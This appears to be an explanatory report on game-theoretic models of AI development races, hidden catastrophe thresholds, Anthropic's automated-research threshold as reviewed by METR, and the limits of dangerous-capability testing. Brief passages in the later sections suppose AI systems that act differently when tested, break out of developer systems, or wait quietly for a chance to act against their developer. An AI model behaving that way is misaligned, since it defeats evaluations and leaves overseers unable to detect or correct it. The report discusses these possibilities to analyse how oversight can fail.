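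If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize. A player's chance of winning is its own *Q* raised to the power *α*, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all players. *α* measures how decisive a lead is. With two players, one whose *Q* is 10% above its rival's has a 52% chance of winning if *α* is 1 and 72% if *α* is 10.

Polborn assigns a payoff of −1 to catastrophe, 0 to surviving without the prize, and *π* to winning. A player with a *π* of 0.1 would accept at most a one-in-eleven chance of catastrophe if victory were otherwise certain. A *π* of zero matches the initial view of Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who thought a Nazi victory was better than any chance of ending humanity.

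A player below the highest level can loosen its restrictions to that level without adding risk, because the player at the highest level has already set the risk. Loosening them improves its chance of winning, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level.

Would one of them go slightly higher? A small step of size *d* raises its chance of winning by *α*(*N* − 1)/(*N*²*Q*) × *d*, and winning is worth *π*. The chance that the threshold lies within the step is *h* × *d*. A catastrophe would cost the player 1 plus its expected share of the prize, *π*/*N*. The size of the step cancels out, as in the basic stopping rule, and the player has no reason to take a small step if

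*α × (N − 1)/N² × π/Q ≤ h(Q) × (1 + π/N)*

Multiplying both sides by *Q* and dividing by (1 + *π*/*N*) gives Polborn's condition:

*(N − 1)/N² × π/(1 + π/N) × α ≤ h(Q) × Q*

The right side is the *survival elasticity*, the percentage by which the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls when the level rises by 1%. If a 1% rise cuts that chance by 2%, for example from 60% to 58.8%, the elasticity is 2.

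The player who values the prize most has the strongest reason to go higher, so its *π* alone determines where everyone ends up. If four players have a *π* of 0.01 and a fifth has 0.1, the result is the same as if all five had 0.1.

With *π* at 0.1 and *α* at 10, the left side is 0.238 for two players and 0.157 for five. If each level is equally likely to be the threshold, the lowest risk that satisfies the condition is about 19% with two players and 14% with five. Two players who would each accept at most a 9% risk in exchange for certain victory therefore end up with a 19% risk and an even contest.

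The condition covers only small steps, and AI capability often advances in large ones. With five players at the 14% level, one would gain by jumping about 17% above the others. Polborn's full condition, which covers jumps of any size, raises the lowest stable risk for five players to about 16%, which is still lower than for two players.

Adding rivals helps here because a small lead is less likely to beat all of them, while a catastrophe harms each developer almost as much as before. Polborn uses the condition for small steps to prove that two is the worst number of developers for any *π* up to 1. A lone developer would take no risk, since it would win the prize anyway. This last result is less realistic, because better AI also creates new value, which would tempt even a monopolist to continue.

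As in Diekert's game, a reckless equilibrium always exists, because if one player has removed every restriction, the others cannot reduce the risk by keeping theirs. Polborn notes that players can avoid this outcome if they move one after another instead of all at once.

### One threshold or several

Harm from AI misuse is closest to Diekert's structure, because every public model can add to the number of attacks. Polborn's structure fits dangers that begin when any system first gains an ability, such as escaping human control.

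Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, also assume that only the leader can cross the threshold. They find that two companies that observe each other perfectly advance at least as far as a company whose rival never leaves the starting level, but no further than one that always believes its rival is about to stop. In one numerical example, these limits are 1.9 units of progress, with a 44% chance of disaster on the way, and 3.5 units, with a 78% chance. The equilibrium they calculate for that example is at the upper limit.

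Developers may not share a threshold. Companies differ in their safeguards, security and release conditions, which help set the danger level. If one company reached a given level without a catastrophe, that would not prove the level safe for another. Suppose three developers each make the same advance, with a 10% chance of crossing a threshold. If they share one threshold, the total chance of a catastrophe is 10%. If their thresholds are independent, it is about 27%. The real situation probably lies between these two cases, because the companies use similar methods but don't protect their models equally well.

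In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) gives each company its own chance of causing a catastrophe that would hurt all of them. He uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three racing companies go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In his model, a common rule chosen to maximize the companies' joint payoff would lengthen this transition to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%. These figures illustrate the incentives and are not forecasts.

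Gan calculates how much another month of delay must reduce the total hazard of the transition before a company will accept it. Under the common rule, the required reduction is 0.0025. For a racing company it is 0.083, of which 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize and the rest from discounting and ignoring the risk to others. The contest's share is so large partly because Gan chose the contest's strength to reproduce the 18-month race.

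In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of companies, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. This is the opposite of Polborn's pattern. Polborn's leader bears the full extra risk of moving beyond everyone else. Each of Gan's companies controls only its own part of the total hazard, and that part shrinks as companies join, so each has less reason to slow down. If Gan instead keeps each company's hazard fixed, companies don't necessarily speed up as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

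Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors make the race riskier. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and each puts a larger share into speed as the number of companies grows. Polborn co-wrote both papers, and their results differ because they are based on different assumptions.

| Model | Source of the catastrophe | Effect of more developers |
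|---|---|---|
| Diekert | Total use passes one threshold | More risk in his worked case |
| Polborn | The highest level passes one threshold | Less risk, unless the prize is very large |
| Gan | Each company has its own chance of causing it | More risk in the cases he calculates |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Companies spend too little on safety | More risk |

A government therefore has to decide where the danger comes from before it can tell whether merging AI companies would make a catastrophe less likely. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving companies more resources always speeds up progress, but when there are few companies it can lower the risk, because they also spend more on safety.

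Sharing research can change the structure of the competition between developers. Gan calculates that if every company immediately published all its findings about capability, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and their publications also reach foreign rivals.

### Why an uncertain threshold weakens agreements

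If companies would all be better off stopping, they might agree to stop. Research on climate treaties suggests that such an agreement is much easier to keep when everyone knows where the threshold is.

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) starts from an experiment by Milinski and colleagues. Six players each received €40, and in each of ten rounds they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, each player had a 90% chance of losing that remaining money. If all six had contributed €2 every round, they would have met the target and kept €20 each, but only five of the ten groups reached it.

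The players could not communicate, and Barrett argues that a treaty would have solved their problem. Suppose all six agree to pay €20 each and one withdraws. The other five can cut their total contribution to €84, knowing that the sixth will pay the missing €36 to avoid a probable loss. The player who withdrew keeps €4 instead of €20, so nobody has a reason to leave.

This threat works because everyone can see exactly when the fund is short. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of ten countries 20, and one more unit of effort costs the country that makes it 1. If the countries know they are exactly one unit short, that unit saves the country 20. If they don't know where the threshold is, the same unit might lower the chance of catastrophe by only 2 percentage points. That is worth 4 to the ten countries together but only 0.4 to the one that pays for it, so no country has enough reason to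 make the effort even though the group would benefit. Barrett concludes that an uncertain threshold normally makes coordination collapse, while uncertainty about the size of the damage makes little difference.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this in the laboratory. Fear of a known threshold made successful cooperation almost certain, even when players did not know how much damage crossing it would do. When they did not know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then varied the amount of uncertainty about its location. In theory, cooperation succeeds when the range of possible thresholds is narrow and fails when it is wide, and the players' behavior changed sharply around the predicted dividing line.

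Another experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, is closer to the situation in AI. Every group succeeded when the players knew the threshold. Uncertainty generally hurt coordination, especially when players did not know the probabilities of the possible thresholds. AI developers have no agreed probabilities either. However, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews this research and finds that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

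These results are compatible with Diekert's cautious equilibrium, which can survive without a known threshold, because the two groups start in different positions. Diekert's users begin at a level they know to be safe and can avoid the danger by staying there, whereas the players in the climate experiments had to pay to get out of danger. AI companies could, like Diekert's users, coordinate on today's highest level, but only if that level is safe and they can check that nobody has gone beyond it.

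A declared threshold gives companies a number to agree on, but it doesn't make the danger rise any more abruptly at that number. A company that slightly exceeds the agreed limit might add only a little risk, and it would keep the commercial advantage.

### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a terrible risk may not stop a race. In his model, two players decide whether to deploy a powerful AI system first. If it is unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe, no matter who deployed it.

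Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, each player would lose 200 in a catastrophe, and the player who comes second gets nothing. Each player's expected loss from catastrophe is 40. The player who goes first expects 0.8 times the system's value, minus 40, minus 10, while the other expects −40. Because both face the same expected loss of 40, going first is better than coming second whenever the system is worth more than 12.5, but it brings an expected profit only above 62.5.

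Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region". With a system worth 30, the first player expects to lose 26 by deploying, which is still better than losing 40. A worse catastrophe widens the region without discouraging deployment. If the damage doubles to 400, the value needed for a profit rises to 112.5, but the value that triggers deployment stays at 12.5.

Confidence in one's own safety work makes matters worse. If a player thinks its system has an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance, going first appears to reduce its expected loss by 20. That exceeds the cost of deployment, so the player would go first even if its system were worthless. Both players may believe that their own system is the safer one.

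The size of the catastrophe cancels out if the rival will deploy anyway, and just as dangerously. It matters again if one player's restraint persuades the other to wait. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this in a model where two companies can change speed at any time while a safe level of capability rises steadily, as it might when defenses improve. If the risk of going beyond the safe level is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. At intermediate risk, the companies may either race or pace themselves. At high risk, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. Faster progress in safety also makes pacing easier to sustain.

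Tan therefore disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about whether greater danger promotes restraint, and the disagreement depends on how rivals respond. Gan finds that when one company slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments that rivals find credible.

### What rivals know about each other

A company can respond to a rival's restraint only if it can observe that restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies hide their newest capabilities until they deploy them. The longer capabilities stay hidden, the bigger the lead a company can build before its rival reacts, and the harder pacing becomes. In *Racing to Ruin*, if news that one company has stopped would take too long to reach the other, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

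Trust also matters in a version of that model where both companies would prefer to stop together, but each fears that the other will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster news doesn't always help, because it also reduces the downside of waiting for the other company to stop first.

Knowing how capable a rival is can have the opposite effect from knowing that it has stopped. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) study two competitors who choose how much safety to give up for performance. Both have less reason to sacrifice safety if they learn that they are far apart in capability, but they may race harder if they learn that they are close. The second effect dominates when a tiny lead almost guarantees victory, so publishing capabilities then adds danger, though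 openness is often safer when luck plays a larger part.

Regular public rankings of AI models could therefore intensify a close race, while inspections that confirm a pause could help end it.

### What the companies say

Company leaders have described their position similarly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so," Fudenberg and Koh report. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September, Amodei publicly called for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support.

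Taken at face value, these statements describe a coordination problem, in which each company would stop if it knew the others had. But a company that planned to keep going while its rivals paused could say the same thing, so the statements alone don't show whether the companies face a coordination problem. The statements may also be self-interested. In a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies may favor common rules because such rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Critics of the September proposal warned that government intervention could mainly protect the established companies.

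On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model, making every company spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, because the companies would use the added safety to race faster. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would fall to about 4%. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed shared limits that would address speed directly, but no company has yet agreed to be bound by them.

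## Crossings that nobody observes at the time

A developer that stops at the highest capability level reached so far relies on that level being safe. In the basic model it is safe, because any crossing is observed immediately. AI developers, however, may pass a threshold without noticing.

Some crossings go unobserved because nobody has measured the capability. A model may have a dangerous ability that its developer never tested for, or a company may internally use a model that outsiders have never seen. In other cases the harm has begun but takes time to appear. Thieves may have copied a model's weights without using them yet, or a group may be months into preparing an attack that AI made possible.

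Better testing can uncover an overlooked ability, but it won't reveal what someone who steals the model plans to do with it. A year without incidents makes it less likely that a disaster is already on its way, but it doesn't show what the latest model can do.

### A disaster that may already be on its way

Liski and Salanié compare delayed harm to skating on thin ice. The first crack triggers the disaster, but the ice may hold for a while, and a skater who turns back before it breaks will fall in closer to the shore. Their planner, unlike the skater, can't see the crack. She knows the stock's history, but she observes only the catastrophe, which follows the crossing after a random delay.

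The delay depends on a rate, *λ* (lambda), which is the chance per unit of time that a triggered catastrophe strikes. The average delay is 1/*λ*. If *λ* is 0.5 a year, the average is two years, and a triggered catastrophe has a 39% chance of striking within the first year.

If nothing has happened so far, either the threshold is still ahead or the stock has passed it and the delay has not run out. The probability of getting this far without a catastrophe is the sum of the two:

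*p = 1 − F(M) + K*

*M* is the highest level the stock has reached so far, and 1 − *F(M)* is the probability, judged at the start, that the threshold lies above it. *K* is the probability, also judged at the start, that the stock has passed the threshold but the catastrophe has not yet happened. To calculate *K*, the planner multiplies the probability of each possible threshold below *M* by e^(−*λt*), where *t* is the time since the stock first passed that level, and adds up the results.

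The *legacy* is the probability that past steps have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has appeared:

*L = K / p*

Suppose a developer takes one large step with a 20% chance of crossing the threshold, and *λ* is 0.5 a year. Just after the step, the legacy is 20%. After a quiet year, *K* is 0.2 × e^(−0.5), or 0.121, and *p* is 0.8 + 0.121, or 0.921. The legacy is therefore 13%. After four quiet years it is 3%.

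How much a quiet period shows depends on the average delay.

| Average delay | Legacy just after the step | After one quiet year | After four quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 years | 20% | 13% | 3% |
| 10 years | 20% | 18% | 14% |

If disasters usually take a decade to appear, four years without one are only weak evidence of safety. In the basic model the delay is zero, so the legacy is always zero.

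### Why fast progress keeps the legacy high

Two developers can reach the same level with different legacies. Suppose one makes the whole advance in the example today, while another has spread it evenly over the past five years. Either way, the advance had a 20% chance of crossing the threshold. The first developer has a legacy of 20%, but the second has a legacy of only 8%, because a catastrophe triggered by its early steps would probably have appeared by now.

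When progress never pauses, new steps add to the legacy while quiet time reduces it. If the threshold hazard, *h*, is constant and the stock rises at a steady speed, *v*, Liski and Salanié's equations imply that the legacy settles at

*L = h × v / λ*

as long as this is less than 1 and no catastrophe occurs. For example, if progress brings a 10% yearly risk of crossing and *λ* is 0.5, the legacy settles at 20%. If progress becomes twice as fast, it settles at 40%. At five times the original speed it climbs towards 100%, so the developer becomes nearly certain that it has already triggered something. Each new step arrives before the developer has learned much about the last few.

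### Boldness or caution

A high legacy can make a planner either bolder or more cautious, depending on whether lowering the stock would limit the damage. Liski and Salanié prove a theorem for each case, and one condition shows what separates them. A planner who stops advancing does so where

*g = λ/(λ + r) × [(1 − L) × h × D + L × D′]*

As before, *g* is the gain from another unit of stock and *D* is the damage from a catastrophe. *D′* is the extra damage from each additional unit of stock, and *r* is the planner's discount rate. The fraction *λ*/(*λ* + *r*) reduces the expected loss because the loss comes later.

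The terms in brackets give two reasons for restraint. If the planner hasn't crossed the threshold, another unit might trigger a catastrophe. If she has, another unit might worsen the catastrophe she has already triggered. The legacy determines how much weight each reason gets.

Suppose first that the damage is the same at every stock level, so *D′* is zero. Then only the fear of triggering a catastrophe holds the planner back. That fear weakens as the legacy rises, because the disaster may be coming anyway, and so she takes more while she can. In the earlier example, where the gain was 2 and the damage 1, she stopped at 0.5. With an average delay of two years and a discount rate of 5%, the condition holds at 0.55 if the legacy is zero, at 0.64 if it is 20%, and at 0.77 if it is 50%.

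Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. Their theorem applies when a planner starts from a low stock and cannot do much to limit the damage. The stock then never falls, and the higher the legacy when she stops, the higher the stock. They simulate a planner who must decide how far to let an infection spread when too many cases might cause the health system to collapse. If she values economic activity highly, she stops at 50 infections, in the model's units, with no legacy, but would aim for 110 if she were certain that a collapse was coming.

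The other theorem covers cases where a lower stock would greatly reduce the damage. A planner with a high legacy may then retreat, wait, and advance again as quiet time makes her more confident. For example, suppose she has already gone further than she would choose to go now, the gain is still 2, and each unit of stock adds 22 to the damage. With the same delay and discount rate, she retreats if the legacy is above 10%. She would therefore retreat one year after the large step, when the legacy is 13%, but not if she first considered retreating after two years, when it is 8%.

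In Liski and Salanié's simulation of this case, the planner puts more weight on preventing deaths and starts with 230 infections. She immediately imposes a complete lockdown, relaxes it gradually if the health system doesn't collapse, and eventually lets infections return to 230. A higher legacy makes the lockdown longer but doesn't change the final number of infections.

### When a crossing raises the risk from then on

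In *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026), crossing the hidden threshold raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from zero to a fixed positive level, and the planner can't see that this has happened. A catastrophe ends all further benefits. Because the yearly risk after a crossing is constant, the catastrophe follows after the same kind of random delay as in Liski and Salanié's model, so the planner updates her beliefs in the same way. But she can't retreat, because she can't lower the stock and its size doesn't affect the damage.

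They find that three things influence her choices. While she thinks the threshold is still ahead, she goes slowly because a crossing is irreversible. If she survives for a time, she becomes more confident that it is still ahead, which gives her more reason to be careful. If the stock nears the highest level at which the threshold could lie, she becomes almost certain that she has passed it. Slowing down would then probably be too late to prevent a crossing, so she speeds up again.

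A planner has reason to become more careful after a long quiet period, because she is less likely to be facing a disaster already and so has more to lose. This runs against the common intuition that a quiet period is a reason to relax.

### Watching for a change

In both models, nothing reveals a crossing until the catastrophe arrives, but real systems may show signs earlier. For example, a lake that has passed a pollution threshold may have more frequent algae blooms before its fish die. Ecologists can look for such signs with *quickest detection*, a family of statistical methods for raising an alarm as soon as possible after a change without raising too many false ones. Factories also use these methods to notice when a machine has started making faulty parts.

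One version keeps a running score that starts at zero. After each reading, the observer adds 1 to the score and multiplies the result by how many times more likely that reading is in a lake that has passed the threshold than in a healthy one. Suppose high algae readings occur a third of the time in a healthy lake and two-thirds of the time in one that has passed the threshold. After adding 1, the observer doubles the score for a high reading and halves it for a low one. Five high readings in a row take the score from 0 to 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62.

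If the observer sets the alarm at 50, it sounds on the fifth reading. In a healthy lake, that alarm would take at least 50 readings on average to sound by mistake. Raising the level to 500 makes false alarms much rarer, but the alarm would then take eight readings to sound even if every reading were high.

The method works only if a crossing changes something people measure and they know which readings are normal. AI developers can take readings too, but new models are infrequent and each is a large step. Suppose a capability index normally rises by 10 points a year and the pace doubles. After six months the index is only 5 points above its old trend. If individual models often score 5 points above or below the trend, an observer may need several more models to tell a faster pace from one unusually good release.

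### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic faced much the same problem in 2026, when it had to judge whether AI had doubled the pace of its own progress. Anthropic had defined and declared that threshold itself, and a hidden threshold will be even harder for a company to notice.

Anthropic can meet its threshold for automated research in two ways, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. One is to build a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to make, or expect to make, as much progress in a year as would normally take two. This second way counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.

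In May, the evaluation organization METR (2026) had already questioned how Anthropic assessed this danger. It agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but judged that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. But according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, its private report gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic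 risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR published its review on November 5, almost four months after July 15.

On the same day, METR released a broader study of how fast Anthropic was progressing. From August 12 to October 29, its staff examined internal data on training, staffing and test results, and interviewed about 15 employees. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

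| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not have surprised the team |
| Anthropic's capability index, main analysis | 1.9×, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 2.8× |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4× |

The interval in the main analysis covers uncertainty about each model's score, but not the choice of models. Brinsa notes that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make the later increase look larger. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists two explanations METR considered for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its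 models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR also had to judge what had caused the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these answers little weight as evidence about overall progress.

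One would still expect a large gap between personal and overall speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains that overall progress also depends on training compute, which AI has not sped up. Better methods must therefore arrive about two to three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, the work must speed up by the square of that, about four to nine times. The necessary speed-up grows as the easier discoveries run out, perhaps to ten times. Cotra concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

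### What outsiders could check

Outsiders have had to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could tell readers when a conclusion depended on something they couldn't see.

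Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capability and safety partway through the study. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. These facts make the estimate harder for anyone else to confirm, though they don't show that it is wrong.

Outsiders can miss a crossing, as even the public evidence shows. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in pace. Adding unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change look more likely. Someone who watched only product launches would have seen the change later, if at all.

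In October, Anthropic warned potential investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterward, and on November 2 it added that this had already happened. On November 9, it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told potential investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner points out that both judgments can be true, since the first is about one model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

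Counting expected progress lets a company act before test results confirm that the pace has changed. This makes sense because benchmark scores appear only after the research behind them is finished. But it also makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind or publish how much acceleration it expected, and the forecasts METR saw were redacted.

### Testing the delay models against AI

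Liski and Salanié wrote about pandemics and the climate, and Guillouet and Martimort wrote about environmental risks. Applying their models to AI is an inference, and METR's findings support only part of it. The findings show that progress can be hard to recognize when it happens, but they provide no evidence that a catastrophe is coming, and METR judged the risk from the July models to be low.

The findings matter for the speed in the legacy formula. If Anthropic's progress has doubled and nothing else has changed, the legacy would eventually settle at twice its former level, provided that both values are below 100%. However, nobody knows the threshold hazard or the delay for any AI catastrophe, so there is no credible estimate of that former level.

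The exponential delay is a bigger problem. Liski and Salanié chose it to keep the mathematics manageable, and it implies that a triggered catastrophe is equally likely to strike in any short period, however long it has been pending. An AI catastrophe might instead need a minimum time to unfold. If a weapon takes at least two years to build, the planner learns nothing from the first two quiet years, and a legacy of 20% stays at 20%. An AI system that waited for a good opportunity to act against its developer would make the problem worse, because it could stay quiet whenever people were looking for trouble.

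Uncertainty about the average delay also makes quiet years less reassuring. Suppose a planner thinks the average is equally likely to be six months or ten years, and that her last step had a 20% chance of crossing the threshold. After four quiet years, the legacy, or the chance that she has already crossed it, is about 8%, compared with 3% if she knew the average was two years. Nearly all of that 8% comes from the possibility that the average is ten years.

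Some features of AI make the models too pessimistic. Both models assume that nobody can stop a catastrophe once a crossing has triggered it. But police might catch thieves before they use a stolen model, or a developer might find and remove a hidden flaw. A planner who can still prevent a triggered disaster has more reason to investigate and less reason to be fatalistic. AI could also cause many different disasters, and having perhaps triggered one is no reason to risk another, unless the first would destroy everything the second could harm.

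Whether retreat helps depends on how the developer released the model. Shutting down an online service could limit the damage from an attack already in preparation, which resembles the case where a high legacy calls for caution. If the weights have been published, the situation is closer to the case where a planner becomes fatalistic. But that planner bears all the damage herself, so a company can't use her reasoning to justify advancing when most of the damage falls on others.

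To estimate a legacy, a planner needs an accurate history of how high the stock has been and when. For AI, the relevant date is often when a developer's own staff began using a model, which may be months before its release, and some models may never be released. Brinsa describes the dates on which models became available to most of Anthropic's employees as some of the most useful information in METR's study. Without those dates, an outsider would start counting the quiet years too late and would miss some steps.

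## Capability evaluations as warnings before a crossing

The planner in the basic model can find out whether a level is safe only by reaching it. AI developers, by contrast, can test a model before anyone outside the company uses it, and can test unfinished versions while training continues. If the tests work, a developer may learn that it is close to a dangerous level while it can still stop.

Whether a test gives warning in time depends on when the danger begins. If a model becomes dangerous only once the public can use it, a test between training and release is early enough. If a model is dangerous as soon as it exists, for example because it can break out of its developer's systems, a test of the finished model comes too late. The warning then has to come from testing a weaker model or an earlier version of the same model.

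### How a dangerous-capability test works

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual evaluation methods in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The method that requires the least work is comparing a new model with one already judged safe. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks, the developer can infer that it is safe too.

That argument fails when the new model scores higher. Testers then look for bottlenecks, the abilities without which an attack would probably fail. If experts think novices cannot make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, testers check whether the model can guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. The most demanding method simulates a large part of an attack. Novices work through a stand-in for the real steps, with and without the model, and testers measure how much the model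 raises their success rate.

All of these methods depend on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through tools, prompting or extra training. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organization tries to avoid the second kind of failure. Its staff first use a small set of practice tasks to choose software for the model to work with. They then run the model six times on each main task and check suspicious runs for cheating. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

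A model that completes a task without cheating has the ability to do it, but one that fails may still succeed for someone who tries harder. A test therefore gives a lower bound on ability but no upper bound. Models may also behave differently when people test them than when people use them.

### How far past a threshold a model can go unnoticed

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this lower bound mathematically. They assume that danger lies on a single scale and that testers can order their tests along it. An AI model always fails tests above its true level and may pass or fail those below it. The testers' estimate is the most severe danger they detect, so it can be too low but never too high.

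The quality of the tests is a rate, *r*, which measures how readily they detect danger at each point on the scale. (It has nothing to do with the discount rate, which also had the symbol *r*.) The chance that the tests find nothing above some level *x* is

*exp(−∫ r(u) du)*

where the integral runs from *x* to the AI model's true level. If *r* is constant, the chance of missing the crossing of a declared threshold is e^(−*r* × *d*), where *d* is how far beyond the threshold the AI model has gone. At the threshold itself *d* is zero, so the chance of missing it is 100%, however good the tests are.

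Bova and colleagues put the threshold at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, then compare good tests with tests a quarter as sensitive. Setting the sensitivities to 2 and 0.5 reproduces their results. They also consider a case in which testers have few tests for dangers above level 6, where the sensitivity falls to 0.1. The table gives the chance that the tests miss the threshold being crossed.

| AI model's true level | Sensitivity 2 | Sensitivity 0.5 | Sensitivity 2, but 0.1 above level 6 | Sensitivity 0.5, but 0.1 above level 6 |
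|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 14% | 61% | 14% | 61% |
| 7 | 2% | 37% | 12% | 55% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 8% | 9% | 41% |

If danger rises by one unit per period and testers keep testing at every level, the better tests detect the crossing 0.5 periods late on average, and the weaker ones detect it 1.5 periods late, if at all. The estimate of danger is also about 1/*r* below the true level, which is half a unit for the better tests and two units for the weaker ones.

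Testers who never look much beyond the threshold can therefore miss a crossing permanently. But testers who look only for the most severe dangers won't see the trend leading up to the threshold, so the crossing will surprise them. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a fixed testing budget between severe dangers and those close to the estimated level of today's models.

Their numbers are illustrative because, they explain, nobody can yet estimate the sensitivities from real evaluations, which do produce false alarms and may miss dangers that arise from a combination of abilities. But the delay doesn't depend on the particular numbers. As long as tests detect only what a model can already do, and detect it imperfectly, testers will tend to notice a crossing only when the model is already some way past the threshold.

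### What a clean result is worth

To interpret a result, testers also need to consider how likely the danger seemed before the test. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed the danger threshold, and their test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. The test would clear 20 of the dangerous models and 810 of the safe ones, so 2.4% of the 830 cleared models would be dangerous. If weak elicitation meant that the test caught only half of the dangerous models, it would clear 50 of them, and 5.8% of all cleared models would be dangerous.

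| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Chance of danger after a clean result | Chance of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.4% | 47% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 36% |

After an alarm from either test, the model is still probably safe, because safe models are much more common in this example. A developer under pressure to release could easily dismiss such an alarm, even though it more than triples the chance that the model is dangerous.

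The starting belief matters as much as the test. If the testers had put the chance of danger at 50%, perhaps because the model was a large jump from the last one, a clean result from the better test would still leave it at 18%.

A second clean result helps if the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. In the original example, it would lower the chance that the model is dangerous from 2.4% to about 0.5%. But if both tests use the same inadequate tools, a dangerous model that passes one will probably pass the other. The second result then adds little, and even a long list of such results can provide much less assurance than it seems to.

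### Safety margins

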